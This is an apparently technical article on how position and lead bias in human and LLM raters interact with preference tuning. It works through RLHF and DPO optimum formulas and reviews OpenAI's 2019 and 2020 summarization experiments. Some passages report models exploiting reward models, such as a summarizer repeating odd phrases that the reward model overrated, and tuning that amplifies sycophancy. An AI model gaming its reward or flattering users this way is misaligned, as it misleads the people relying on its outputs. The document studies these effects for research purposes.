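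Developers can do better than averaging if they keep the results for the two orders separate. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two orders together identify both the preference and the order effect, which a single order cannot separate. If d is the true reward difference and γ is the order effect, the log-odds of preferring A are d + γ when A comes first and d − γ when it comes second. In the example with γ = 1.5, these are 2.0 and −1.0, so half their sum gives d = 0.5 and half their difference gives γ = 1.5. The proof assumes that the order effect is the same in both orders and is the judge's only bias. If a judge gives verdicts without probabilities, it also has to compare many pairs before developers can estimate its log-odds.

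Some developers discard the pairs on which a judge changes its verdict. If the two verdicts are independent, A wins a share σ(2d) of the remaining pairs, regardless of the order effect. In the example that share is 0.731, so discarding removes the order effect but makes the preference look stronger than it is. It also removes about two-thirds of the pairs, most of them close calls.

Averaging can also misrank answers when the order effect is stronger for some than for others. Suppose that A beats a third answer by 0.5 and B beats the same answer by 0.4, with order effects of 1.5 for A and 0.1 for B. After averaging, A wins 57.5% of its comparisons and B wins 59.8%. Both still correctly rank above the third answer, but B wrongly ranks above A when they are compared indirectly through their win rates.

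Position bias distorted a measure of self-preference in the data that Żatuchin reanalyzed. Llama 3.1 70B chose between product descriptions written by people and by models. Its choice depended on the order of the descriptions for 72% of items when the model-written one was its own, and for 26% when another model had written it. As a result, it appeared to favor its own descriptions 19.5 percentage points less than those of other models. Among the items it decided the same way in both orders, its own descriptions were 1.9 points ahead.

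### What swapping cannot remove

The derivation treats d as the difference in quality between two answers, but d is really whatever makes a rater prefer one answer to the other regardless of order. It can be split into two parts:

d = q + b

Here q is the difference in quality and b is a bonus for some feature of the content, such as drawing on the opening of an article. Suppose a summary built from the opening is worse than its competitor, with q = −0.3, but the rater gives it a bonus of b = 0.5. Then d = 0.2, and the rater prefers the worse summary 55% of the time. The bonus stays with the summary when the order changes, so averaging over both orders removes most of γ but none of b. Collecting more labels, or adding raters with the same bias, only makes the wrong result look more certain.

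The preference for longer summaries shows how such a bias persists when the order is swapped. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, judges saw every pair in both orders, yet the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons. Some of the longer summaries may have been better, because they had room for more facts. The longer summary's share fell to 57% after the researchers made the summaries about the same length. A similar precaution against lead bias would be to compare summaries that draw equally on each part of the article, or at least to record how much each one draws on the opening.

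A rater could favor the opening of a source by not reading the rest. Someone who checks a summary against only the first few paragraphs of a long report will recognize the facts from them. But they may doubt a correct fact from page ten, and they won't notice if the summary leaves out the most important finding, on page twelve. Training on these judgments would reward summaries that draw mostly on the start of the report.

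Raters who give extra weight to the opening of the answer, as in Asch's experiment, instead reward answers that put their best material first, wherever in the source it came from. This may encourage models to write in the style of a news story without making them neglect the end of a document. The two biases could also occur together. A summary that follows the order of its source begins with the source's opening, so a rater who reads only the first lines of both would find that they match.

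Researchers could test for either bias by moving one thing at a time. They could put the same factual error at the start, middle or end of an answer and measure how much it lowers the rating in each position. They could also move the passage that supports a claim to a different part of the source and see whether raters still accept the claim. These relocation tests would be like those used on models that answer questions, but would test the rater instead.

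The closest result for LLM judges comes from *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which tested how well models find errors in financial documents. The models found errors best in the last third of a document, less well in the first third, and worst in the middle. A judge with this weakness would tend to miss mistakes in the middle of a long answer. But judging involves more than finding errors, and the errors may have been harder to find in some sections than in others. Because the models did best at the end, the result does not support the idea that LLM judges share the lead bias of news text.

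The evidence about human raters is indirect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* and the comparison of human raters with Vicuna measured preferences between response slots, not how carefully people read each part of a text. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that web highlights cluster near the start of documents, but highlighting is a different task from rating. The most suggestive evidence comes from an early preference-tuning experiment in which paid labelers liked summaries made of an article's first three sentences (lead-3). That preference is often reasonable for news, so by itself it does not show whether the labelers were judging the facts or the position.

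## What should preference tuning do to an inherited shortcut, in theory?

In theory, preference tuning makes a shortcut more common if raters favor it, makes it less common if they dislike it, and leaves its frequency unchanged if they are indifferent. Even a slight preference among raters can change the model a great deal. These results follow from a formula that assumes training reaches its optimum, which real training does not.

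### The formula

Reinforcement learning from human feedback weighs reward against the penalty for leaving the reference policy. For a prompt x, it maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x could be a news article with a request to summarize it, and y is one possible summary. The reward model gives that summary the score r(x, y). The model being tuned generates it with probability π(y|x), and the reference policy does so with probability π_ref(y|x). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the summaries that the model being tuned generates. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

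Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the model that does best on this measure:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The star marks the optimum, and ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual probabilities, one divides each product by Z(x), the sum of the products over all possible summaries. The proof is short, because substituting the formula turns the quantity above into

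β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the tuned model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*. DPO has the same optimum.

Rewards appear in the formula only divided by β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding the same amount to the reward of every summary of an article changes nothing.

### The odds of using a shortcut

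To apply this to a shortcut, sort all possible summaries of an article into those that rest on its opening and those that do not. The odds of the shortcut are the total probability of the first group divided by that of the second. Adding up the formula over each group gives

odds after tuning = odds before × (average of e^(r/β) with the shortcut) / (average of e^(r/β) without it)

where each average is over the reference policy's own summaries in that group. If the rewards in the two groups differ only by a constant Δ in the shortcut's favor, the ratio is e^(Δ/β), so

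log-odds after tuning = log-odds before + Δ/β

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general result that preference tuning makes a yes-or-no feature of an answer more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher with the feature than without it. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, but the proof holds for any such feature.

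Suppose that 60% of the reference policy's summaries rest on the opening, so the odds are 1.5. In any comparison between such a summary and another kind, a share s of raters prefers the one from the opening. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the optimum for a pair of answers in terms of this share, under the Bradley–Terry model:

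odds after tuning = odds before × (s / (1 − s))^(1/β)

With s = 52.5%, the fraction is 0.525 / 0.475 = 1.105, which corresponds to a reward difference Δ of 0.1. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, and 1.105 to the tenth power is 2.72. Multiplying the odds by 2.72 raises them from 1.5 to 4.08, so the share of summaries that rest on the opening rises from 60% to 80.3%. The table gives this share for other values of β and for raters with the opposite preference.

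| β | Raters prefer the opening 47.5% of the time | 50% | 52.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.6% | 60% | 62.4% |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 60% | 64.7% |
| 0.1 | 35.5% | 60% | 80.3% |
| 0.05 | 16.9% | 60% | 91.7% |
| 0.02 | 1.0% | 60% | 99.6% |

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 for most of their experiments but 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts. The same raters' preferences would therefore shift the model by about 20 percentage points at 0.1 and by less than five at 0.5. Published values of β are comparable only when the rewards are on the same scale, because rescaling the rewards changes the effect of a given β.

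### Survival, amplification and correction

The middle column of the table shows the case where the shortcut survives. If both kinds of summary have the same reward, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. A weaker penalty only gives rewards more influence, and here the rewards favor neither kind. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, emphasize that β has no effect here because one might expect a weaker penalty to reduce the model's inherited preference.

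A shortcut that produces worse summaries can survive preference tuning if raters are biased in favor of those summaries. The previous section split the reward difference Δ into a difference in quality q and a bonus b for some feature of the content, so that Δ = q + b. If summaries from the opening are worse by 0.3 and raters give them a bonus of 0.3, then Δ = 0 and the shortcut stays at 60%.

A larger bonus makes the shortcut more common. In the earlier example, q was −0.3 and b was 0.5, and raters preferred the worse summary 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, this preference would raise the shortcut's frequency from 60% to 91.7%. The effects of the raters' bias and the inherited habit multiply, so it matters a lot whether raters lean the same way as the training text.

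Preference tuning corrects the shortcut only if raters penalize it more than they reward it, and the more common the shortcut already is, the stronger their preference against it must be to bring it down to a given share. With β = 0.1, raters must choose the other kind of summary 56.5% of the time to reduce the shortcut's share from 60% to 10%, and 66.4% of the time to reduce it from 99% to 10%. A 52.5% preference against the shortcut reduces a 60% share to 35.5%, but a 99% share only to 97.3%.

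The formula applies to each article separately, so ideal tuning could also teach a model when to rely on the opening. Suppose half the articles are like the cricket report, where the opening is a good summary, and half are like the pizzeria story, where it is a poor one. If the reference policy relies on the opening 60% of the time for both kinds, and raters prefer the better choice 52.5% of the time, tuning raises that share to 80.3% for the first kind and lowers it to 35.5% for the second. The overall share falls only from 60% to 57.9%, so a developer who measured nothing else would miss that the model had become much better at choosing.

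Average rewards can also be misleading, because the formula averages e^(r/β), which gives the highest rewards extra weight. Suppose nine in ten summaries from the opening of an article have a reward of 0 and the tenth has 0.5, while all other summaries have 0.1. The summaries from the opening then average 0.05 less than the others. With β = 1, tuning reduces their share slightly, from 60% to 59.1%. With β = 0.1, it raises their share to 89.7%, because the few with a reward of 0.5 take most of the probability. This is an improvement if that high reward is deserved, but if it comes from a quirk of the reward model, the quirk determines which summaries the tuned model favors when β is small.

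Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward differences predict the direction of change. They took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Picking the best of several replies applies pressure similar to training with a penalty, though the two methods are not the same.

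### Raters who prefer typical text

The worked example assumes a preference about position. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general bias that could have the same effect. They argue that raters prefer text that is typical, meaning text to which a base model already gives a high probability. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily read statements as more truthful. Zhang and colleagues add this typicality bias to the reward:

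r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Any positive α raises the reference probabilities to a power above 1, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely, much as lowering a model's sampling temperature does. When several answers are equally useful, such as different jokes about coffee, the tuned model concentrates on the ones the base model already favored.

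The main evidence comes from HelpSteer, where people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a base model. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in average log-probability per token multiplied the odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model (estimated α = 0.57) and by 1.47 with GLM 4.5 (estimated α = 0.65). But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. If clearer answers are both more helpful and more probable, some of the apparent bias is good judgment.

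A second test used five smaller base models and four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, with the lowest figures for human comparisons of summaries. In this test the researchers did not match the answers on correctness, so the figures provide little evidence about bias. The models would also tend to agree with the raters if they assigned higher probability to better answers.

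The estimates of α cannot be used directly in the exponent, because they were fitted to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Inserting α = 0.57 with β = 0.1 would give an exponent of 6.7. For answers of 100 tokens, the equivalent weight on the whole log-probability is 0.0057, which gives an exponent of 1.06. Even then, if one of two such answers has a log-probability that is higher by 0.1 per token, the bias alone multiplies its odds by about 1.8.

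Typicality bias does not necessarily strengthen every common shortcut, because the exponent applies to single answers, and a common kind of answer may consist of many individually rare ones. The table shows the effect of an exponent of 2 on three invented reference policies that all use the opening 60% of the time, assuming all the summaries are equally useful.

| Summaries from the opening | Other summaries | Share from the opening after tuning |
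|---|---|---|
| 6, each with probability 10% | 40, each with probability 1% | 94% |
| 6, each with probability 10% | 4, each with probability 10% | 60% |
| 60, each with probability 1% | 4, each with probability 10% | 13% |

The first row probably comes closest to describing news. There are only a few natural ways to condense the first three sentences of an article, whereas summaries that combine facts from further down can vary a great deal. A summary that reads like a news lead may also feel right to raters who read the news. If so, the training text and the raters would both favor material from the opening, even if no one had a view about position. This is an inference, because the HelpSteer comparison did not measure where in a source the answers got their material.

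### Does tuning make a model's answers collapse?

Typicality bias is one explanation for mode collapse, in which a tuned model gives nearly the same answer again and again. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the penalty causes a related problem, even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. They think a tuned model should reproduce the raters' preferences, so that if 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the model chooses apples 70% of the time. The optimum does this only if β is 1 and the reference policy gives both answers the same probability. If the reference policy favors one answer, that bias carries over into the tuned model. For example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that uses the opening 60% of the time, raters who prefer the opening 52.5% of the time produce a model that uses it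 62.4% of the time.

The distortion grows as the reference policy becomes more one-sided. If the reference policy chooses one answer 99% of the time and raters are evenly split, the tuned model also chooses that answer 99% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority preference nearly disappears, preference collapse. They drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference policy often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model was much more even. Length is one likely reason, because each additional token lowers an answer's probability. Large imbalances between single answers are therefore normal and don't necessarily mean that the model almost always uses one kind of summary.

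Stopping training early reduces this distortion but cannot remove it, because the training target is itself distorted. Replacing the KL divergence with another common measure of distance does not help. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which rewards variety and does not pull ordinary answers toward the reference policy. In their tests, it brought the models 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences.

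Matching the raters is a sensible goal for questions of taste, but less so for a summary that has to contain the main facts. If 47.5% of raters mistakenly prefer a worse summary, the model should not write it 47.5% of the time.

The exponent 1 + α/β combines the two explanations. The 1 comes from the penalty, which preserves the reference policy's lean and so can preserve a shortcut on its own. The α/β term comes from raters who share that lean, and it can strengthen the shortcut.

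*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but that probability can be extremely small. GX-Chen and colleagues mention 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that setting, if raters prefer the opening 52.5% of the time, the optimum would have less than one chance in 10^43 of producing any other kind of summary.

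*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) presents evidence that tuned models can also be too varied. The paper divides the similarity among a model's answers to one prompt by the similarity among human answers, so a ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people. For four small instruction-tuned models writing code, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Qwen models were more varied than human programmers, and the two Gemma models were less varied. On opinion surveys, three of the four models had ratios between 1.6 and 2.9.

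Their paper shows that instruction-tuned models do not always end up with too little variety. It does not show that preference tuning leaves variety intact, because the researchers did not compare models before and after that stage. A model can be more varied than people and still less varied than it was before preference tuning. The researchers studied further supervised fine-tuning on human answers, which brought the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and moved them closer to 1 on the code, from above and below. Skobelev and colleagues also cite earlier findings that preference tuning reduces variety.

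### When position and quality always occur together

So far, the reward has represented what raters prefer. In practice, a reward model must infer this from examples, and it may credit the wrong feature. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a well-known case from the video game CoinRun. The coin that the player has to collect is always on the right, so a program in training can learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin.

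The same can happen with summaries. Suppose a reward model adds a points for containing the main facts and c points for drawing on the opening. In its training data, the main facts are always in the opening, so every summary has both features or neither. Raters prefer the summaries with both, by a reward difference of 0.4. The data determine only the sum, a + c = 0.4. Every way of dividing the 0.4 predicts the raters' choices equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind would not separate a from c.

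The division matters when the reward model scores summaries of an article like the pizzeria story, where the main facts come later. One kind of summary then has those facts, and the other has the opening. The table shows what ideal tuning would do on that article, starting from 60% with β = 0.1.

| Points for the facts (a) | Points for the opening (c) | Share from the opening after tuning |
|---|---|---|
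| 0.4 | 0 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 98.8% |

These outcomes range from near-complete correction to near-complete reliance on the shortcut, even though all three rows have the same unbiased raters. The raters never saw an article that separated the two features. The network that learned to tell stars from moons by their location had the same problem, except that here the shortcut is in the reward model. How a reward model divides weight between the two features depends on which is easier to detect, and the opening is usually easier to recognize than importance.

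*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) documents the problem in several standard reinforcement learning environments. Reward models made almost no errors on test data like their training data, but programs trained to maximize their scores performed poorly. The programs moved into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. Irrelevant features that happened to accompany good outcomes made this worse, as did inconsistent preferences.

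Real news data are less extreme than the example, because some important facts appear late. But a stronger inherited shortcut also leaves raters with fewer chances to give evidence against it. As Shapira and colleagues point out, only pairs that contain one answer of each kind can determine the reward difference between the two kinds. If developers draw both summaries from a model that uses the opening 60% of the time, 48% of the pairs are mixed, compared with only 2% if the model uses the opening 99% of the time.

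### Where real training departs from the theory

The formula describes the end point of training, and developers usually stop well before it. Chen and colleagues measured the shortfall by checking how often a tuned model assigns a higher probability to the answer raters preferred than to the one they rejected. Four open models from 2023 and 2024 did so for 40–54% of pairs, depending on whether the researchers adjusted for answer length. Perfect training on the same preferences would typically have reached 73–99%. These models are old, and the unadjusted figures are too low because preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their probability. Even after the adjustment, the gap was at least 19 percentage points.

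If training moves a model steadily from the reference policy toward the optimum, stopping early weakens both amplification and correction, so 80.3% is better read as a limit than as a forecast. However, errors in the reward model can shift the result in any direction, and their effect tends to grow as the tuned model moves away from the kind of answers raters compared.

With DPO, even training that appears successful can leave a habit in place. For each pair, DPO minimizes

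L = −log σ( β log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l) / π_ref(l)] )

where w is the answer that won the comparison, l is the one that lost, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The loss depends on how far the tuned model has moved from the reference policy, and not on which answer it now favors. Suppose the reference policy is 100 times as likely to write the losing answer as the winning one. With β = 0.1, training that cuts this ratio to 2 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.52, although the model still favors the loser. Cutting the ratio to 1 would lower the loss only to 0.49, so nothing special happens at the point where the order changes. Chen and colleagues found that DPO seldom reversed the reference policy's order in practice. In the ideal case, by contrast, a 52% majority of raters would be enough to overturn a 60–40 lean with β = 0.1.

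The theory also assumes that developers know what share of raters prefers each answer. Many datasets contain only one judgment per pair, which looks the same as a unanimous preference, and the formula would give a unanimously preferred answer infinite odds. This does not happen because one network learns from all the pairs at once, so conflicting judgments on similar pairs partly cancel. How well they cancel depends on which pairs the network treats as similar, and the formula does not predict this.

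Finally, basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new summaries throughout training and the reward model scores each one, so a new way of relying on the opening at least receives a score. DPO compares only the summaries in its set, and its effect on other summaries depends on how the network generalizes. If the set came from a model that nearly always used the opening, it contains few mixed pairs, and changing β cannot add more.

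## What happened when summarizers were trained on human preferences?

OpenAI tuned summarizers on human preferences in two early experiments, with different results. In 2019, tuning made a small model copy whole sentences, often starting with the first. In 2020, after the researchers had changed the labeling and much else, a larger tuned model copied less than its base model. Labelers in both experiments liked summaries made of a news article's first three sentences (lead-3). Neither team set out to study position, so most of the evidence about it is indirect.

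### 2019: a model that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 separately on CNN/Daily Mail and on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. The model received only the first 500 tokens of each text, roughly 375 words, and wrote up to 75 tokens. Paid labelers saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. The researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward model, setting β to 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

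The labeling was online: during training, labelers kept judging summaries from the newest version of the model, and the researchers retrained the reward model on the growing set of labels. The main models started directly from the base model and used 60,000 labels each. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the human summaries to produce the supervised model, then applied preference tuning to that model.

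The table combines three measurements: how often a summary opened with the first three words of the source, what share of its sentences appeared whole in the source, and how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate. The sentence figures come from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a shorter account of the same work.

| | News: same first three words | News: copied sentences | News: accurate | Reddit: same first three words | Reddit: copied sentences | Reddit: accurate |
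|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.4% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 1.3% | 3.7% | 6 of 30 |
| Base model, then preference tuning | 77.6% | 97.5% | 29 of 30 | 28.3% | 71.0% | 26 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 9.4% | 16.4% | 19 of 30 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 8 of 30 |
| Supervised model, then preference tuning | 16.6% | 30.4% | 20 of 30 | 7.9% | 6.0% | 11 of 30 |
| Human references | 5.1% | 3.3% | – | 0.6% | 1.1% | – |

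In both collections, preference tuning multiplied the base model's odds of opening with the source's first three words by about 30. Under the odds formula for ideal tuning, a small reward advantage for such openings would be enough to produce this increase. If the advantage were the same for every text, it would be about a third of the reward's standard deviation for news and a tenth for Reddit.

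### More copying, or more of the opening?

These figures may overstate how much tuning amplified lead bias, because they count summaries that open with the source's first three words but miss those that paraphrase its first sentence. The measure therefore rises when a model copies more, even if it draws on the same part of the article as before. In one example, the base model paraphrased the news that bad weather had grounded a solar plane in China for two weeks. The tuned model copied one sentence from the article with much the same news and another about how long the stop had lasted.

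After tuning, copied sentences became about 12 times as common on news, and summaries that opened with the source's first three words became about 7 times as common. On Reddit, the increases were about 19-fold and 22-fold. The comparison is rough because one measure counts sentences and the other counts summaries, but openings taken from the source did not clearly increase faster than copying in general. The base model may already have tended to start at the top of the source when it copied, and tuning may have mainly made it copy more.

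The tuned model also rarely copied uninformative openings. Ziegler and colleagues looked at Reddit posts that begin with words like "hi" or "so" and news articles that begin with a short label and a colon ("Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown"). The model repeated the first three words of these texts only 1.4% of the time for news and 0.2% for Reddit. In a plot of 256 texts from each collection, the longest copied passages come from varied places in the texts.

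This counter-evidence has limits. A summary that dropped "Winner:" and copied the rest of the sentence would count as skipping the preamble, even though it still used the article's first sentence. The base model also skipped preambles, so preference tuning may not have taught this skill. And the copied passages could come only from the article's first 500 tokens, because the model never received the rest.

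Copying made the summaries accurate, because a sentence copied whole from an article usually remains true. The tuned model's news summaries were accurate in 29 of 30 cases, compared with 6 of 30 for the base model. The supervised model paraphrased more and often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. A labeler who cared only about accuracy would have had good reason to choose the copying model over the other two.

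### What did the 2019 labelers want?

For each comparison, Ziegler and colleagues had three labelers judge each of 1,024 texts, in random order, and counted the majority's choice. Labelers preferred lead-3 to the human references on 89% of news articles and 97% of Reddit posts, and preferred the tuned model to the references on 84% and 96%.

Accuracy does not easily explain these preferences, since the researchers found the references accurate and thought they conveyed the overall message better. In OpenAI's account, labelers wanted to work quickly, and the rule "if the summary copies, then select it" let them do so. They were instructed to penalize summaries for including information that wasn't in the source, but had no instruction against copying. Finding a sentence in the source is much faster than deciding whether a paraphrase is correct.

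The Reddit result supports this explanation, because the first three sentences of a personal story are often only background. Agreement on the best of four Reddit summaries was also low. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler 38%, compared with 25% for random choice. (These figures are from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 46% for agreement between researchers and labelers.) But nobody recorded how the labelers worked, so the rule is an inference from their choices.

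Cutting the articles may also have lowered the references' ratings. A journalist summarizing a whole article could include a fact from its last paragraph. If labelers saw only the shortened text, as seems likely, that fact would have looked invented, and their instructions told them to penalize invented facts. Lead-3 could not have this problem. The cut is less likely to explain the Reddit results, because the posts are shorter. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an account of the 2020 experiment, reports that news articles were more than twice as long as Reddit posts.

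The best evidence that labelers liked the opening itself comes from comparing lead-3 with the tuned model. On news, lead-3 and the model's summaries both consisted almost entirely of copied sentences and had similar length limits, so copying can hardly explain why labelers preferred lead-3 on 60% of the articles. (On Reddit, they preferred it on 55% of the posts.) But labelers may have preferred lead-3 because three consecutive sentences read well together, or because those sentences contained the main news. The researchers did not test three consecutive sentences from later in the text, which would have helped separate these explanations.

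### 2020: new labelers and a supervised start

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix the mismatch between researchers' and labelers' judgments. They collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check quality. They paid labelers by the hour, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who did worst. Labelers wrote what each summary seemed to say without having read the original post, and then compared the two summaries. This revealed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss.

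Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019, because people choosing at random between two summaries would agree 50% of the time.

The models had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters. Before preference tuning, they had learned to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts. All the preference data also came from Reddit. The researchers then tested the models on news without further training.

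### Why lead-3 won again on news

The new labelers also rated lead-3 above the human references on CNN/Daily Mail, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Lead-3 was about 50% longer, and longer summaries tended to score higher because they covered more. The researchers estimated that lead-3 would have scored 5.68 at the references' length, so length explains most of the gap.

The researchers then examined 143 of the comparisons. Labelers had rated lead-3 at least three points above the reference in 20 of them, and had favored the reference by a similar margin in seven. Of the 20 references rated below lead-3 by that margin, 13 omitted a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The references come from the highlights on news sites. Editors often wrote these for people who had already seen the headline, but the dataset leaves the headlines out.

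One article was about a Dutch technology firm that hired pole-dancing robots to draw people to its event in London. The reference summary says the robots were made from old car parts and names the artist who built them, but omits the firm and the event. It scored 3 out of 7. The article's first three sentences, which explain who hired the robots and why, scored 7. Someone who had not seen the headline would have good reason to prefer them.

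Removing the 20 cases would have improved the references' relative score by about 0.5 points, closing most of the original gap. That figure overstates how much the defects matter, because the researchers selected those cases for their large margins and did not remove the seven that favored the references. But the defects are real and probably affected the 2019 comparisons too, since those used the same kind of news references.

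The 2020 labelers judged Reddit summaries differently from the 2019 labelers. Stiennon and colleagues report that simple extracts did poorly on Reddit. In one post, a woman asks how to apologize to her boss after forgetting to send in her schedule. The post's first two sentences, which give the women's ages and say that the writer has two jobs, scored 3 out of 7 as a summary, while the human reference scored 6. These labelers seem to have rated openings by how well they summarized the text, which is what a developer would want.

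### What the reward models preferred

The researchers also used their reward models to compare the human references for Reddit posts with several simple extracts. The table shows how often each reward model scored the reference higher.

| Reference compared with | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| First two sentences | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| First three sentences | 63.0% | 56.4% |
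| Three random sentences, in their original order | 69.5% | 59.5% |

Both reward models usually scored the reference summary above the first three sentences of a Reddit post, so a model that always copied those sentences would not have maximized its reward. The first three sentences outscored the reference more often than random sentences did, by 6.5 percentage points with the smaller reward model and 3.1 with the larger. Part of that advantage may come from coherence, since both reward models scored the first three sentences higher in their original order than shuffled. Any bonus for position itself was therefore probably small.

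The reward models had other faults, including a stronger preference for longer summaries than the labelers had. In a separate test, the researchers trained a model against an earlier reward model and let it move very far from its reference policy. The reward model's predictions stayed high while labelers' opinion of the summaries collapsed. The model repeated odd phrases such as "stubbornly postponees" for one post after another, rather than copying the opening. When the penalty for moving away from the reference policy was weak enough, an error in the reward model affected the summaries more than any inherited habit did.

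### Copying rose in one model and fell in the other

Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that also occur in the source in the same order. The table shows this share at each stage of training.

| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 1.3B | 76.3% | 59.5% | 64.8% |
| News, 6.7B | 76.2% | 56.9% | 51.2% |
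| Reddit, 1.3B | 66.7% | 49.0% | 53.3% |
| Reddit, 6.7B | 61.4% | 48.9% | 46.0% |

The larger model's overlap on news fell by 25 points, 19 of them from supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning lowered the larger model's overlap by about six points on news and three on Reddit, but raised the smaller model's by about five points on news and four on Reddit. There was only one final model of each size, so it is unclear whether size caused the difference. Even the larger model overlapped with news articles more than the human references did (36.8%).

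The labelers had at most a mild preference for copying. When they compared two Reddit summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, they chose the one with more overlap 58.0% of the time. The figure fell to 52.7% for summaries from the tuned 6.7B model, and to 49.6%, or no preference, for news summaries from a model trained on news. The labelers' preference on the 1.3B model's summaries is hard to dismiss as laziness, because the researchers chose the more copied summary 62.3% of the time on the same set, and weak models make mistakes when they paraphrase.

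The overlap figures do not measure where in the source the copied words came from. A model could copy less and still take all its facts from the opening. The 2020 results are therefore evidence that preference tuning need not make a model copy more, but they provide little evidence about lead bias.

### Why the two experiments are not a controlled comparison

It is tempting to conclude that careful labeling fixed the problem. But many things changed between the experiments.

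| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Start of preference tuning | Base model, in the main runs | Supervised model |
| Preference data | News and Reddit, separately | Reddit only |
| Labeler's task | Pick the best of four | Compare two |
| Timing of labels | During training | In batches between rounds |
| Input limit | 500 tokens | 512 tokens, for the tuned models |
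| Summary length | Up to 75 tokens | Under 48 tokens |
| β | 0.1 for news, 0.03 for Reddit | 0.05 |
| Measures of copying | First three words, whole sentences | Word pairs in order |

The input limit is one of the few things that hardly changed between the two studies, so truncation cannot explain why their results differed. Truncation could still have made both sets of models draw more on the opening of news articles. The β values are not comparable because the two teams scaled their rewards differently.

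The 2019 experiment gives closer evidence on one of these changes, the starting point. With labelers from the same company and the same β, preference tuning raised the share of news summaries with the source's first three words from 10.4% to 77.6% when it started from the base model, but only from 9.4% to 16.6% when it started from the supervised model. This may partly be because the supervised model was already more accurate on news and so had less to gain from copying. On Reddit, though, the supervised model was hardly more accurate than the base model, and copying still increased much less from the supervised start. The comparison is also imperfect because each run's reward model learned from that run's own summaries.

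The labelers preferred the model tuned directly from the base model to the one with a supervised start on 74% of news articles and 80% of Reddit posts, so they would evidently have rewarded more copying. A supervised start can therefore limit a habit that raters favor, at least for the amount of training used here, and it probably contributed to the lower rate of copying in 2020. The effect of better labeling is harder to isolate because no one trained the same model on both sets of labelers' choices.

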